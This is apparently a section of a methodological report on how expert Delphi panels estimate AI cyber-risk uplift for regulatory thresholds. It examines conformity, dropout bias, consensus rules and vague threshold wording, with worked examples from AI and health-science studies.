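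| Task | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

After the first discussion, the groups were less than two points apart, but on the second task they differed by more than 15 points before they had discussed it. Perhaps the first discussion gave each group a way of thinking that its members carried into the later tasks. One member of Group B wrote on the last task that, "from discussion", whether a puzzle resembled a real network mattered more than whether it was hard.

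The experts may also have disagreed from the start without the easiest task revealing it. Nobody collected private estimates for all five tasks before the groups met, so the data can't show whether they did. The groups were also tiny. Group A shrank from four people to three after the second task, and Group B from three to two.

The split would greatly affect when a regulator required safeguards. Suppose they were required once the chance of success doubled from the 25% baseline to 50%. Based on Group A's answers, a model would need safeguards once it could solve the fourth task, but based on Group B's, even a model that solved the fifth would not need them.

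If SaferAI had put everyone in one room, the experts might have settled on either view or something in between, and the narrow range of their answers would have looked like solid knowledge. Dividing a panel into groups that don't communicate is an easy way to find out how much the answer depends on a particular conversation. The facilitator should then treat the estimates within each group as only partly independent, because the members may have talked one another into the same rationale.

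Close agreement can also arise without discussion. In SaferAI's later study, the five simulated experts gave estimates that varied less than the human experts' did, although they answered only once and never saw each other's estimates. All five were the same language model with different job descriptions, so they may have agreed because they shared knowledge and gaps in knowledge.

### Losing a minority warning

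Conformity does the most damage when one expert knows something important that the others don't. In the earlier extortion example, the regulator accepts up to $100 million a year of added harm, and a level 3 model exceeds this if attackers succeed more than 10% of the time. On a panel of eight, seven experts might answer 8%, while the eighth, who has watched criminals try out a new technique, answers 40%. The panel's mean is then 12%, the added harm is $130 million, and level 3 becomes the capability threshold.

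The eighth expert then sees the mean, wonders whether 40% was an overreaction and moves three-quarters of the way towards it, to 19%. This lowers the mean to 9.4%, and the added harm now appears to be about $91 million. The capability threshold moves up to level 4, although the criminals' technique works as well as before. If the panel had reported its median, the answer would have been 8% in both rounds, and the eighth expert's warning would not have affected it.

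The same thing can happen to a minority that sees less danger. If seven experts answer 11% and one who knows of an effective defence answers 2%, the mean is 9.9%. If that expert then moves three-quarters of the way towards the mean, the new mean is 10.6%, and the developer has to add safeguards that may not be necessary.

When most experts think a probability is small, losing a high answer to conformity changes the mean more than losing a low one, because a lone dissenter can be only a few points below the others but might be 30 or 60 points above them. **For rare but serious harms, conformity is therefore more likely to delay safeguards than to bring them in early.** The opposite holds for steps of an attack that nearly always succeed, because the outliers there can only be low.

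Whether the panel should keep a warning depends on the reason behind it. An expert who gave 40% after misreading the question should revise that estimate. But the final figures don't show whether an expert corrected a mistake or gave in to the group, so the facilitator needs to ask people who make large changes why they made them. The prostate cancer panel did this with an optional text box that appeared whenever someone changed a score. An AI panel could require an answer for any change large enough to affect the threshold and publish the reasons with the result.

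### The facilitator's summary

Experts on an anonymous panel influence one another only through the facilitator's summary. Niederberger and Spranger cite a review of health studies in which, among those that described their feedback, about 58% gave only numbers, 40% gave numbers and comments, and 2% gave only comments. An expert who sees only a median learns what the others think but gets no reason to agree with them.

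*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that pooled scores conceal differences between groups. If patients all answer 9 and doctors all answer 5, a panel with equal numbers of each has an average of 7, a score nobody gave. Brookes and colleagues recommend showing each group's scores separately. For an AI panel, this could mean separate charts for company staff, academics and forecasters.

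Showing each group's answers on a separate chart can create a new kind of pressure, though. Patients who see that doctors disagree with them may defer to the doctors, and policy specialists might likewise defer to engineers. The facilitator could randomly vary which charts people get, as the health trials did, and check whether one group consistently moves toward another's answers.

Comments give the facilitator even more discretion. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* explains that some researchers pass on every comment, while others include only those from people who gave unusually high or low ratings. The second approach gives dissenters more attention than their numbers would, which is useful when the aim is to catch a rare warning, but it can also make a fringe view look as common as the main one. According to *How Delphi studies in the health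 sciences find consensus*, researchers often don't analyse free-text answers systematically.

Between rounds, Saeri and colleagues showed their panel of AI experts histograms of the answers and the full text of the anonymous comments, with a summary above them. A histogram is better than an average here because a small cluster of very high estimates remains visible. The researchers used language models to help summarise the comments and checked the results themselves.

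Most people who face many pages of comments will probably read the summary and skim the rest. A summary of 80 comments gives most of its space to points that many people made. If only one expert described a specific way for an attack to succeed, a person or language model writing the summary could reasonably leave it out as unrepresentative. Checking the summary for accuracy wouldn't catch the omission, since everything in it might be true. The facilitator could keep a separate list of arguments that only one or two people raised and ask the panel to respond to each.

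### How far the safeguards work

Saeri and colleagues chose the Delphi method partly because they expected it to reduce conformity and the influence of status. Anonymity hides who disagrees with whom, but the feedback still shows panelists the majority's answer. Participants in the health trials were also anonymous, and a third of those who told MacLennan and colleagues why they had changed their scores mentioned other people's scores.

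Sharing reasons should help experts respond to arguments instead of numbers. Brookes and colleagues describe a trial by Meijering and Tobi (2016) that gave some participants only the reasons for the panel's answers and others the reasons plus statistics. Both groups changed their opinions by about the same amount, but those who saw only the reasons agreed less with each other afterwards. This suggests statistics may steer people towards a common answer. A facilitator worried about conformity could send out the arguments first and reveal the numbers only after everyone has revised their answers.

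The IDEA protocol doesn't aim for consensus, which also removes some of the pressure to conform because experts don't need to compromise. SaferAI's pilot followed this protocol, but its two groups still developed strong shared views. Open discussion may well create pressure to agree, whatever the instructions.

Saeri and colleagues had more success in preserving disagreement. They applied no consensus test to the severity estimates, and after three rounds the experts still differed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The combination of anonymity, written reasons and histograms may have helped. The pre-filled answers probably helped too, though they may also have discouraged experts from changing their answers after hearing a good argument.

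### When nobody moves

A panel can also fail because its members ignore good arguments. In the formula, w is then close to 0 for everyone, so the final average is almost the same as the first. The feedback takes up the experts' time but barely changes the result, which depends almost entirely on whom the facilitator invited.

Disagreements about AI risk seem especially prone to this. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to try to persuade each other, and its AI experts and superforecasters still ended up far apart. For disagreements that a Delphi panel can't resolve, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out exactly where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. They cite a study of its limits by Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in which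 people on opposite sides of the debate barely changed their views.

An expert who has already considered the arguments has no reason to change a number if nobody has new evidence. Brookes and colleagues mention earlier research by Rowe, Wright and McColl suggesting that people with more expertise change their opinions less between rounds. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this resistance to improve a group's estimate. That could work for questions where it is the knowledgeable people who hold firm. On AI risk, an expert might hold firm because of knowledge, a public commitment to one side or an employer's interests, and a facilitator would struggle to tell which.

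A disagreement that survives discussion can still be useful if the experts work out what it is about. Groups A and B in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about whether solving hacking puzzles shows that a model could help with real malware. Murray and colleagues recommend testing this more directly, for example with uplift studies that measure how much better people perform a realistic task with a model than without one. The five experts who estimated the effect of the most capable model ended with two answers of 38%, two of 70% and one of 75%. No expert gave an answer near the average of 58%, and a regulator who saw only that average wouldn't know that the experts disagreed about something worth testing.

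## Experts who decline or drop out

An expert who disagrees with the rest of a panel may stop answering its questionnaires. Other experts decline the invitation or skip questions they find hard, and researchers sometimes remove answers afterwards. The panel's average then covers fewer people than the facilitator planned to ask, and it will be skewed if the missing answers would have differed from the rest.

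### What a loss does to the average

Suppose a share d of the panel leaves. Call the average estimate of those who stay S and the average of those who leave L. The full panel would have reported:

full average = (1 − d) × S + d × L

The facilitator reports S instead, so the error is:

S − full average = d × (S − L)

If the 20% of panelists who drop out gave an average answer of 10%, and those who stay average 4%, the full panel's average would have been 5.2%, but the reported average is 4%. The answers also look closer together after the dropouts, which a reader could easily mistake for persuasion even though nobody changed their mind.

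Strictly, L is what the leavers would have said in the last round. Facilitators have only the leavers' last recorded answers, and using these for L overstates the error if the leavers would have moved towards the group.

The panel in the example above lost only 20% of its members, but its estimate was almost a quarter too low. Health researchers often judge attrition by its size alone, which would miss this error. *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a protocol for a study in intensive care, describes a loss of up to 20% as generally acceptable. The elder abuse panel in *Determining Possible Professionals and Respective Roles and Responsibilities* kept 81% of its members, so its organisers considered the risk of bias fairly low.

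### How many people the AI studies lost

SaferAI invited 20 experts to its pilot. Eleven accepted, nine attended, and two of those left after the first hour. Murray and colleagues then excluded two of the seven who finished, so the estimates for the harder tasks come from five experts, a quarter of those invited. For the later ransomware panel, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts. Nine joined, and all nine gave estimates in both rounds.

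Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 of their invitations, and 163 of these (20%) led to completed surveys. Nobody can calculate a response rate for the panelists who came through the public form or the team's networks. Of the 272 panelists, 58 (21%) dropped out before the end of the third round.

A survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked experts directly about AI thresholds. It had only one round, so it wasn't a Delphi study, but it also had trouble recruiting and keeping experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part, after three deadline extensions, and 116 finished. Its flow chart also lists 55 people who did not finish, which would make 171 participants, so one of these figures must be slightly wrong.

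| Study | Invited | Took part | Finished | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, pilot | 20 | 9 | 7 | 5 on the harder tasks |
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware | 43 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Saeri and colleagues | 826 traceable | 272, of whom 163 traceable | 214 | Apparently all 272 |
| Schuett and colleagues | 379 | 166 | 116 | 112 to 161 per statement |

All four studies lost more people before the first question than after it. The formula works for refusals too, with d as the share of invited experts who never joined. For the ransomware panel d is 79%, so if the 34 missing experts would have estimated a probability five points higher than the nine who took part, the panel's average was four points too low. The same gap between leavers and stayers in the 272-expert study would cause an error of only about one point. Many of the 34 may simply have been too busy for a task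 that took weeks or months, in which case there may have been no gap at all. **Refusal can do more damage than attrition, and it is harder to study because people who refuse leave no estimates behind.**

### Whether leavers think differently

*Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates* (Gargon, Crew and colleagues, 2019) examined 31 Delphi studies that chose core outcome sets for medical trials. In 25 of them, roughly 80% or more of the people invited to vote a second time did so. The lowest rate was 45%. Saeri and colleagues lost about 11% of their panel per round, which is good by comparison.

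It is much less clear who leaves. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, which would make the remaining panel look more united than the original. This is plausible, since few people want to fill in long forms for a group that seems to have already decided. But it needs evidence, and the obvious test is to compare the first-round answers of people who left and people who stayed.

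*Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* reports on a panel about home treatment for young people with serious emotional disorders. Only 38 of its 74 members returned the second questionnaire, and their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of the members who dropped out. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers used a very strict test because they were making many comparisons, and with so few people it would probably have missed any difference much smaller than a full standard deviation.

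Other studies compare the backgrounds of experts who left and those who stayed, but not their answers. *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use* reports that its panel shrank from 21 radiologists to 14 after the first round, and that those who left had broadly similar jobs and experience to those who stayed. Radiologists with the same job can still disagree about when to use a contrast agent, so this similarity is weak evidence about whether the dropouts biased the results. The organisers made the later rounds fully anonymous, so they could not tell who left after the second.

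The reasons experts give for leaving a panel don't reliably show whether they disagreed with the group. In *Beyond the canvas*, a study of artistic giftedness, nine of the 120 panel members missed the second round. Five cited lack of time, three personal reasons and one lack of interest. None mentioned disagreement, but people who have stopped believing in a project may also say they are too busy, to be polite to the organiser.

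Dropouts can also change a panel's makeup. In *Developing the Resident Measure of Safety in Care Homes (RMOS)*, the number of residents and carers fell from 19 to 9 between rounds, while the number of researchers and policy makers fell only from 9 to 8. Residents and carers went from 43% of the panel to a third, which gave less weight to the people whose safety the panel was discussing. The organisers attributed the losses to the pandemic and the nature of the group, not to disagreement.

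Among the AI studies, SaferAI's pilot allows a small comparison between experts who left and those who stayed, because two experts' answers stop after the second task. On the first task, the final estimates of the two who left averaged 29.5%, against 27% for the five who continued. On the second, they averaged 34.5%, against 36%. Including the two who left changes the average of the other five by less than one point on either task. One of the two was giving estimates close to their own group's by the time they left, although their opening estimate of 75% would fit the theory that outliers leave. Murray and colleagues say only that two people "had to leave".

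The pilot's published table includes the leavers' answers to those first two tasks. Saeri and colleagues seem to have kept their leavers' answers too, since the sample sizes they give for individual risks match the full panel of 272. Keeping these answers largely avoids the error in the formula, but the final averages then combine answers that experts reconsidered twice with some that they gave in September and never revisited.

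### Skipped questions and removed answers

People can also stay on a panel but skip questions. Every question in the OECD survey was optional. About 160 people responded to each of the first statements, on what qualities a threshold should have, but only 112 to 114 responded to the last ones, on how thresholds should change as AI improves. Averages from the beginning and end of the survey therefore describe different groups. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. If that led sceptics to skip the later questions, the answers to those questions make thresholds look more popular than they are.

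Facilitators can make every question compulsory, but then some experts will invent a number. *A protocol for the development of core outcome sets for effectiveness trials*, written for kidney cancer research, rejects blank answers but lets people choose "unable to score". This at least separates experts who can't judge from those who overlooked the question. On an AI panel, experts would probably choose that option most often for the most capable models. The estimates that matter most for a threshold would then come from the experts who felt most confident, who may not know more than the others.

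Researchers also create gaps when they exclude answers. Murray and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the two pilot experts who misread the question, but those experts' answers appear to be missing from the published table, so readers can't see how much the exclusion changed the result. Researchers who decide what to exclude after seeing the answers could also unintentionally look harder for misreadings among those that surprise them. Publishing the average with and without the excluded answers would address most of this concern.

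The protocol in *Practice Areas, Skills, and Core Competencies of Advanced Practice Physiotherapists* invites only those who complete one round to the next. This simplifies record-keeping, but anyone who misses a deadline is excluded from all later rounds. In *Development of support material for health professionals who are implementing Shared Decision-making*, 16 people answered the second round and 17 the third, so at least one person who had missed a round came back. If an AI panel has only one specialist in some type of attack, excluding people after one missed round could leave later rounds without that expertise because the specialist took a two-week holiday.

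### Best-case and worst-case bounds

When nobody knows what the missing experts would have said, analysts can work out how much their answers could change the panel's average. They replace every missing answer with the lowest possible value, calculate the average, and then do the same with the highest. The full panel's average must lie between the two results.

On the pilot's hardest task, the five usable answers averaged 58%. A missing answer could sensibly be anywhere from the 25% baseline to 100%.

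| Missing experts included | Best case (all say 25%) | Worst case (all say 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| The two who left early | 49% | 70% |
| Also the two whose answers were excluded | 43% | 77% |
| Also the 11 who never took part | 33% | 90% |

If a regulator required safeguards at 50%, as in the earlier example, the reported average of 58% would trigger them, but answers from even two missing experts could have brought the average just below 50%. The bounds for all 20 invited experts are so wide that they are almost useless, because we can learn very little about the other 15 from five answers.

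These bounds are very cautious because they assume that all the missing experts hold the same extreme view. Analysts can also calculate narrower bounds by replacing the missing answers with the lowest and then the highest answer from the remaining experts, here 38% and 75%. The average, including the two experts who left early, is then between 52% and 63%, so safeguards would be required either way. The narrower bounds are safe only if nobody left because their view was more extreme than everyone else's.

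The method fails for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, because one missing answer could make the mean arbitrarily high. The median is still bounded. If a panel of nine loses two members, the full panel's median must lie between the third and fifth lowest of the seven remaining answers, however extreme the missing ones are.

### Which way the threshold moves

Suppose that in the extortion example, where the limit on added harm is $100 million, eight experts estimate that attackers have a 9% chance of success at level 3 and two estimate 16%. The average is 10.4%, which puts the added harm at $106 million, so level 3 becomes the capability threshold. If the two experts with higher estimates leave and the facilitator drops their answers, the average falls to 9% and the added harm to $85 million. The threshold then moves up to level 4, and safeguards come late.

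Losing sceptics has the opposite effect. If eight experts say 11% and two say 3%, the estimated added harm is $91 million. Without the two sceptics, the estimate rises to $115 million, so the threshold drops from level 4 to level 3 and safeguards come early.

For rare harms, outliers mostly give high estimates, so if outliers are the ones who drop out, attrition will tend to delay safeguards, as conformity does. Refusals to join may have the opposite effect. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction has little reason to spend hours estimating its probability, so a panel on that subject may start out too worried and then lose its most worried members. These are both guesses, and no published AI study has the data to test them.

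### Keeping people on the panel

Facilitators mostly rely on reminders, payment and shorter questionnaires to keep experts from dropping out. At least 19 of the 31 studies that Gargon and colleagues examined sent reminders between rounds, but the reports had too little detail to show how much the reminders helped. Reminders are more likely to bring back experts who forgot than those who have lost interest. If the form has pre-filled answers, an expert who has lost interest can satisfy the facilitator by clicking through to the end.

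SaferAI offered 20 experts $200 each to attend a two-hour pilot workshop, and nine declined. Some of those who attended could not accept the money. Payment also can't recruit experts whose employers won't let them take part.

The evidence for shorter questionnaires is somewhat better. Gargon and colleagues found that each ten extra items was associated with a response rate 1.4 percentage points lower, and each ten extra panel members with a rate 0.8 points lower. The number of rounds made no significant difference. The studies they compared also differed in other ways, so shortening a questionnaire might not have the same effect. Even if it did, going from 50 items to 20 would keep only about four more people in every hundred.

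Asking experts fewer questions can also lead to underestimates. To reduce the burden on their experts, Murray and colleagues did not ask about attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. This was sensible, but if AI raised one such step from 85% to 100%, the whole attack's chance of success would rise by a relative 18%, and a model that kept the step at its baseline would leave out that increase. Omitting several such steps would make the panel underestimate P by more.

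*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* suggests sending the first questionnaire only to people who have replied to a preliminary invitation. This would improve retention figures, but partly because some people who would have dropped out would never join the panel. Their first-round answers would then be lost.

It would be more useful for a facilitator to ask everyone who declines or drops out for one number, such as the chance of success with the most capable model, and whether they disagreed with the panel's direction. Many would ignore the request, but some might answer because it would take a minute, rather than the weeks needed for 50 estimates. Giving each expert a random code would let the facilitator link their answers across rounds without storing names beside them, which would have solved the radiologists' problem. If ten of the 34 experts missing from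 the ransomware panel had each given one estimate, SaferAI would have had estimates from more people who stayed away than took part.

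## How consensus is defined and when the rounds stop

After the last questionnaire, a facilitator often wants to report that the panel agreed. That claim depends on a consensus rule, which determines whether the answers count as agreement.

Most rules are of four kinds:

| Rule | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How many experts give the same answer, or neighbouring ones | 70% choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale |
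| Closeness to the median | How many answers lie near the middle one | 90% are within one point of the median |
| Interquartile range | How widely the middle half of the answers is spread | The range is no wider than one point |
| Stability | How much the answers have changed since the last round | The spread changes by less than a set amount |

The same answers can count as consensus under one of these rules but not another. In SaferAI's pilot, which did not aim for consensus, the five final estimates for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Only three of the five (60%) are within ten points of the median, so the group would fail a rule that required 70% of answers to be in that range. It would probably pass a stability rule, because the discussion had barely moved the averages. If one of the experts at 38% had left before the end, three of the remaining four (75%) would have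 been within ten points of the median, and the panel would have met the 70% rule without anyone changing their estimate.

A consensus rule can also miss a warning from a lone expert, such as the one who answered 40% when the other seven answered 8%. Those eight answers have an interquartile range of zero and a percentage agreement of 88%. The panel would fail only one of the agreement rules in the table, the one that requires 90% of answers to be near the median.

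### Agreement, stability and correctness

A panel agrees when its members give similar answers. Its answers are stable when another round would change them little, and correct when they match the facts. Agreement, stability and correctness can each occur without the other two.

The four experts from the earlier example, who start at 1, 2, 3 and 10, can settle on similar answers that are far from the true value. Suppose each expert moves halfway to the group's mean between rounds. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, falls from 0.88 to 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11. In *Initial validity and reliability testing of the SGBA-5*, researchers planned to stop if this figure changed by less than 0.15 between rounds. By that rule, the four experts would stop after the fourth round, with answers between 3.6 and 4.8. If the true value is 2, their mean is still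 4, twice what it should be.

A panel can also reach stable disagreement. The SGBA-5 rule lets it stop once the spread of answers settles, even if the experts remain far apart. This result is useful for an AI threshold because a regulator can learn from it that more rounds won't help and that somebody needs to find new evidence.

Few researchers check stability. Niederberger and Spranger found that in two of the reviews they combined, at most one or two studies had specified it. Researchers also commonly drop a question once the panel agrees on it, which shortens the next questionnaire but means they can't see whether the agreement would have lasted.

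### What published studies do

Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, took a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. Researchers concluded in 86 studies that the panel had reached consensus, yet in only 42 of those had they set a numerical threshold beforehand. **So in about half of the studies that reported consensus, readers can't rule out that the researchers chose the test after seeing the answers.**

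Reporting has not clearly improved since. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* examined 287 studies from 2018 to 2021, having excluded any that did not define consensus. Of these 287, only 36% stated that they had fixed the definition in advance, and 61% did not make clear when they had chosen it. Most used percentage agreement, usually with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%, though the lowest was 40%.

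A reader therefore learns little from the word "consensus" alone. The same review mentions two possible grading schemes. One calls 70% agreement "high" consensus, while the other requires 75% for consensus and 95% for strong consensus. A panel split 70 to 30 would have high consensus under the first scheme but only a majority under the second.

Stopping rules are just as varied. In Diamond and colleagues' sample, 70 panels stopped after a set number of rounds and only 23 stopped for reasons connected with consensus. A fixed number of rounds can end the process while panelists are still changing their minds. But stopping at the first sign of consensus is worse in one respect, because the panel can reach the threshold in any of several rounds and then can't change its mind. If agreement hovers around 65%, it may well reach a 70% threshold in some round, and the facilitator will then stop and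 report consensus.

### Changing the scale changes the result

Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked patients who were waiting for a knee replacement to rate 19 possible goals of the operation, such as less pain or being able to climb stairs. Each patient rated every goal on three scales, in random order. The researchers then counted how many goals enough patients had put in the top category, which was "main goal" on the three-point scale, "very important" on the five-point scale and 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale. These are the results for the 87 patients who completed both of the study's surveys, from the first survey:

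| Cut-off | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60% | 16 goals | 14 goals | 18 goals |
| Over 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| Over 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| Over 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| Over 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The same people, asked about the same operation, agreed on anywhere from none of the goals to 18 of them. This is partly because the top category covers a third of the three-point and nine-point scales but only a fifth of the five-point scale. The categories were also worded differently.

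De Meyer and colleagues found a similar effect in a randomised trial, *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development* (2019), in which 57 participants rated 58 outcomes for research on a skin condition caused by incontinence. The group using a nine-point scale rated 24 outcomes as critical, and the group using a three-point scale rated 13. "Critical" usually covers the top third of either scale, and if it did here, its share of the scale can't explain the gap. Perhaps unsure participants will pick a 7 but hesitate to tick the only box marked "critical". De Meyer and colleagues suggest using the nine-point scale to inform later discussion and the three-point scale for the final decision.

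Lange and colleagues also repeated their survey within two weeks, without showing patients each other's answers. On the five-point scale, the number of goals above 70% rose from 9 to 13. Support for physical activity as a goal rose from 59.8% to 70.1%. In a Delphi study, a facilitator would have sent out feedback between the two surveys and could easily have attributed the increases to it.

For an AI threshold, the effect of a stricter scale or cut-off depends on what happens if the panel fails to agree. Suppose six of ten experts think a level 3 model needs extra safeguards, but consensus requires 70%. The developer can release the model without the safeguards if the regulator requires them only when the panel agrees they are necessary, but has to add them if the regulator waives them only when the panel agrees they are unnecessary. A stricter consensus rule makes the default more likely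 to stand, so a regulator that needs agreement before it acts will tend to act late.

### How small panels agree by luck

If the experts in a field are evenly split on whether a model is dangerous, about a third of randomly drawn ten-person panels would still report consensus, defined as 70% agreement. Each expert drawn is equally likely to say "dangerous" or "safe", so the 1,024 possible sets of answers are equally likely. Seven experts say "dangerous" in 120 of those sets, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in one. That makes 176 sets, so the panel has a 17% chance of reaching consensus that the model is dangerous. It has the same chance of reaching consensus that the model is safe, which brings the total to 34%.

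| Panel size | Votes needed for 70% | Chance on a given side | Chance on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 38% |
| 7 | 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 9 | 7 | 9% | 18% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 34% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 12% |
| 50 | 35 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The chance of a lucky consensus does not fall smoothly with panel size because votes come in whole numbers. Requiring seven votes out of nine is in effect a 78% cut-off. On a panel of ten, cut-offs of 75% and 80% both require eight votes, and either one reduces the chance from 34% to 11%.

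A panel usually answers many questions. If the field were evenly split on 20 of them, a panel of ten would on average report consensus on about seven. Small panels also miss real majorities. When 70% of the field holds a view, a panel of ten reaches the 70% cut-off only 65% of the time.

Facilitators don't draw experts at random, and a panel chosen from one professional network may agree more often than these figures suggest. The calculation also assumes that the experts answer independently, which is only realistic in the first round. In a simulation of three-round panels with 6 to 50 members, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) tested nine measures of consensus and found that seven depended heavily on how readily the experts conformed. The interquartile range was one of the two exceptions, but it was the measure most affected by panel size.

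### Telling experts that the others agree

Feedback may enlarge a majority that arose by chance. In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) studied how experts changed their answers after learning how many of the others considered a category relevant. They found that when the feedback showed agreement of 75% or more, opinion moved further towards the group. When agreement was lower, opinion tended to move away from the group and consensus weakened.

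On a panel of ten, one vote separates 70% from 80%. If the same pattern held there, that vote could determine whether the panel moved toward agreement or away from it in the next round.

The experts may have taken a large majority as a sign that the matter was settled. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* also reports a suggestion by Barrios and colleagues that some experts deliberately vote against a majority that has not yet reached the cut-off. But feedback may not explain the whole pattern. Categories with wide support probably had better arguments for them and might have gained more support anyway as the experts thought more about them. A cleaner test would randomly vary the level of agreement shown to experts on the same question.

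### The rule in the 272-expert study

Saeri and colleagues used a consensus rule for two sets of questions, about who is most vulnerable to each AI risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. The experts answered on a five-point scale. Consensus required at least 90% of the answers to be within one point of the median and a minimum share to be exactly on it. The required share is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement, and the chart notes mention only the 90% test.

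Two invented panels of 100 experts show why the difference matters:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 55 say 5, 37 say 4, 8 say 3 | 5 say 1, 25 say 2, 45 say 3, 25 say 4 |
| Median | 5 | 3 |
| Within one point of the median | 92% | 95% |
| On the median | 55% | 45% |
| 90% test alone | Consensus | Consensus |
| With more than 50% on the median | Consensus | No consensus |
| With more than 60% on the median | No consensus | No consensus |

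Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The consensus rule may have produced some of this gap. Because 5 is the top of the scale, the median can be 5 only if more than half the experts chose it, so any such rating automatically passes the 50% test. A rating with a median of 3 can easily fail it, as panel B does.

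This explanation fails if the researchers applied only the 90% test. With a median of 3, any answer from 2 to 4 would count toward consensus, but with a median of 5 only 4 and 5 would, so consensus should be easier to reach in the middle of the scale. The gap would then be better evidence of real disagreement about moderate vulnerability. Readers therefore need to know which version of the rule produced the two percentages.

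The researchers had good reason not to apply a consensus rule to severity, because reducing an expert's 100 points to a single score would have hidden most of the information in them. For example, one expert might put all 100 points on level 3, "substantial", while another puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". Both have an average severity of 3, so a rule based on averages would count them as agreeing perfectly, even though the first rules out catastrophe and the second gives it a 50% chance. In the study, typical severity scores similarly clustered around "substantial" even though the experts disagreed about catastrophe.

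### Agreeing on words

Experts agree most easily on a statement that each can interpret differently. For example, Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that gives "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale". Almost any expert would agree that such a model needs safeguards, because "sufficient" already means enough to matter.

In the extortion example, attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI and 8%, 12% and 20% of the time with models at levels 2, 3 and 4. An expert who thinks uplift is sufficient once it raises the success rate by half would start safeguards at level 2. One who requires the rate to double would start them at level 3, and one who requires it to triple would wait until level 4. All three would endorse the sentence without having agreed on a threshold. Whoever applies the sentence later would have to choose a level, and a developer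 that wants to release a model has a reason to choose level 4.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks has similar gaps. It refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and the removal of "existing bottlenecks", and Anterola and colleagues note that it does not specify a baseline for the model's help. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues think the two companies' thresholds describe roughly the same harm, but point out that a model could meet OpenAI's without yet triggering Google DeepMind's. This suggests that two companies can appear to agree while requiring safeguards at different times.

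Rewording between rounds can make statements vaguer. In *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, the organisers could reword any statement that missed the threshold and put it to another vote. This makes sense when experts have misunderstood a statement, but it also gives the organisers a reason to soften one that experts understood and rejected.

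A panel of physiotherapy instructors shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Vaughan-Graham and Cott (2016), in *Defining a Bobath clinical framework*, revised 12 statements for the third round, and all 12 passed the 80% cut-off. Most of the discussion had been about terminology, and the panel had shrunk from 94 people to 66 since the first round. The new wording may have cleared up the confusion or removed what people objected to, or some of the objectors may have left.

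A facilitator can check whether experts mean the same thing by the wording they endorse by asking for a number alongside each vote. An expert who agrees that "sufficient uplift" should trigger safeguards would also state the smallest increase in attackers' success that counts as sufficient. If the answers run from 20% to 900%, the panel agrees on the wording but not on the threshold.

### Fixing the rule and reporting dissent

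Before the first questionnaire goes out, the facilitator can publish the scale, the cut-off for consensus, the maximum number of rounds and what will happen if the panel fails to agree. This prevents anyone from trying several scales and cut-offs and reporting the most convenient one. For numerical estimates, the facilitator also has to state how close two answers must be to count as the same. A rule published in advance can still be a poor one, so the facilitator should also work out how often a panel of the planned size would reach the cut-off by chance.

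Some consensus rules cap the share of dissenters as well as requiring a minimum share in agreement. *Standardised outcomes in nephrology*, a protocol for choosing outcomes in dialysis trials, accepts an outcome only if at least 70% of participants score it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% score it 1 to 3. On a large panel, this lets a substantial minority block consensus. On a panel of eight, a single dissenter makes up 12.5%, so the panel could reach consensus even if that dissenter were the one expert who had seen criminals use a new technique. For warnings like that, the facilitator could require the panel to answer the dissenter's argument in writing, whatever the percentages.

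Reporting the questions on which the panel failed to agree is at least as useful as reporting those on which it agreed. *Delphi based consensus study into planning for chemical incidents* (Crawford and colleagues, 2004) reported both, with 39 experts reaching consensus on 183 of 322 statements. The organisers took the unresolved areas to discussion groups at a conference and identified where planners needed further work. If they had published only the 183 agreed statements, emergency planners could have assumed that experts had settled everything important.

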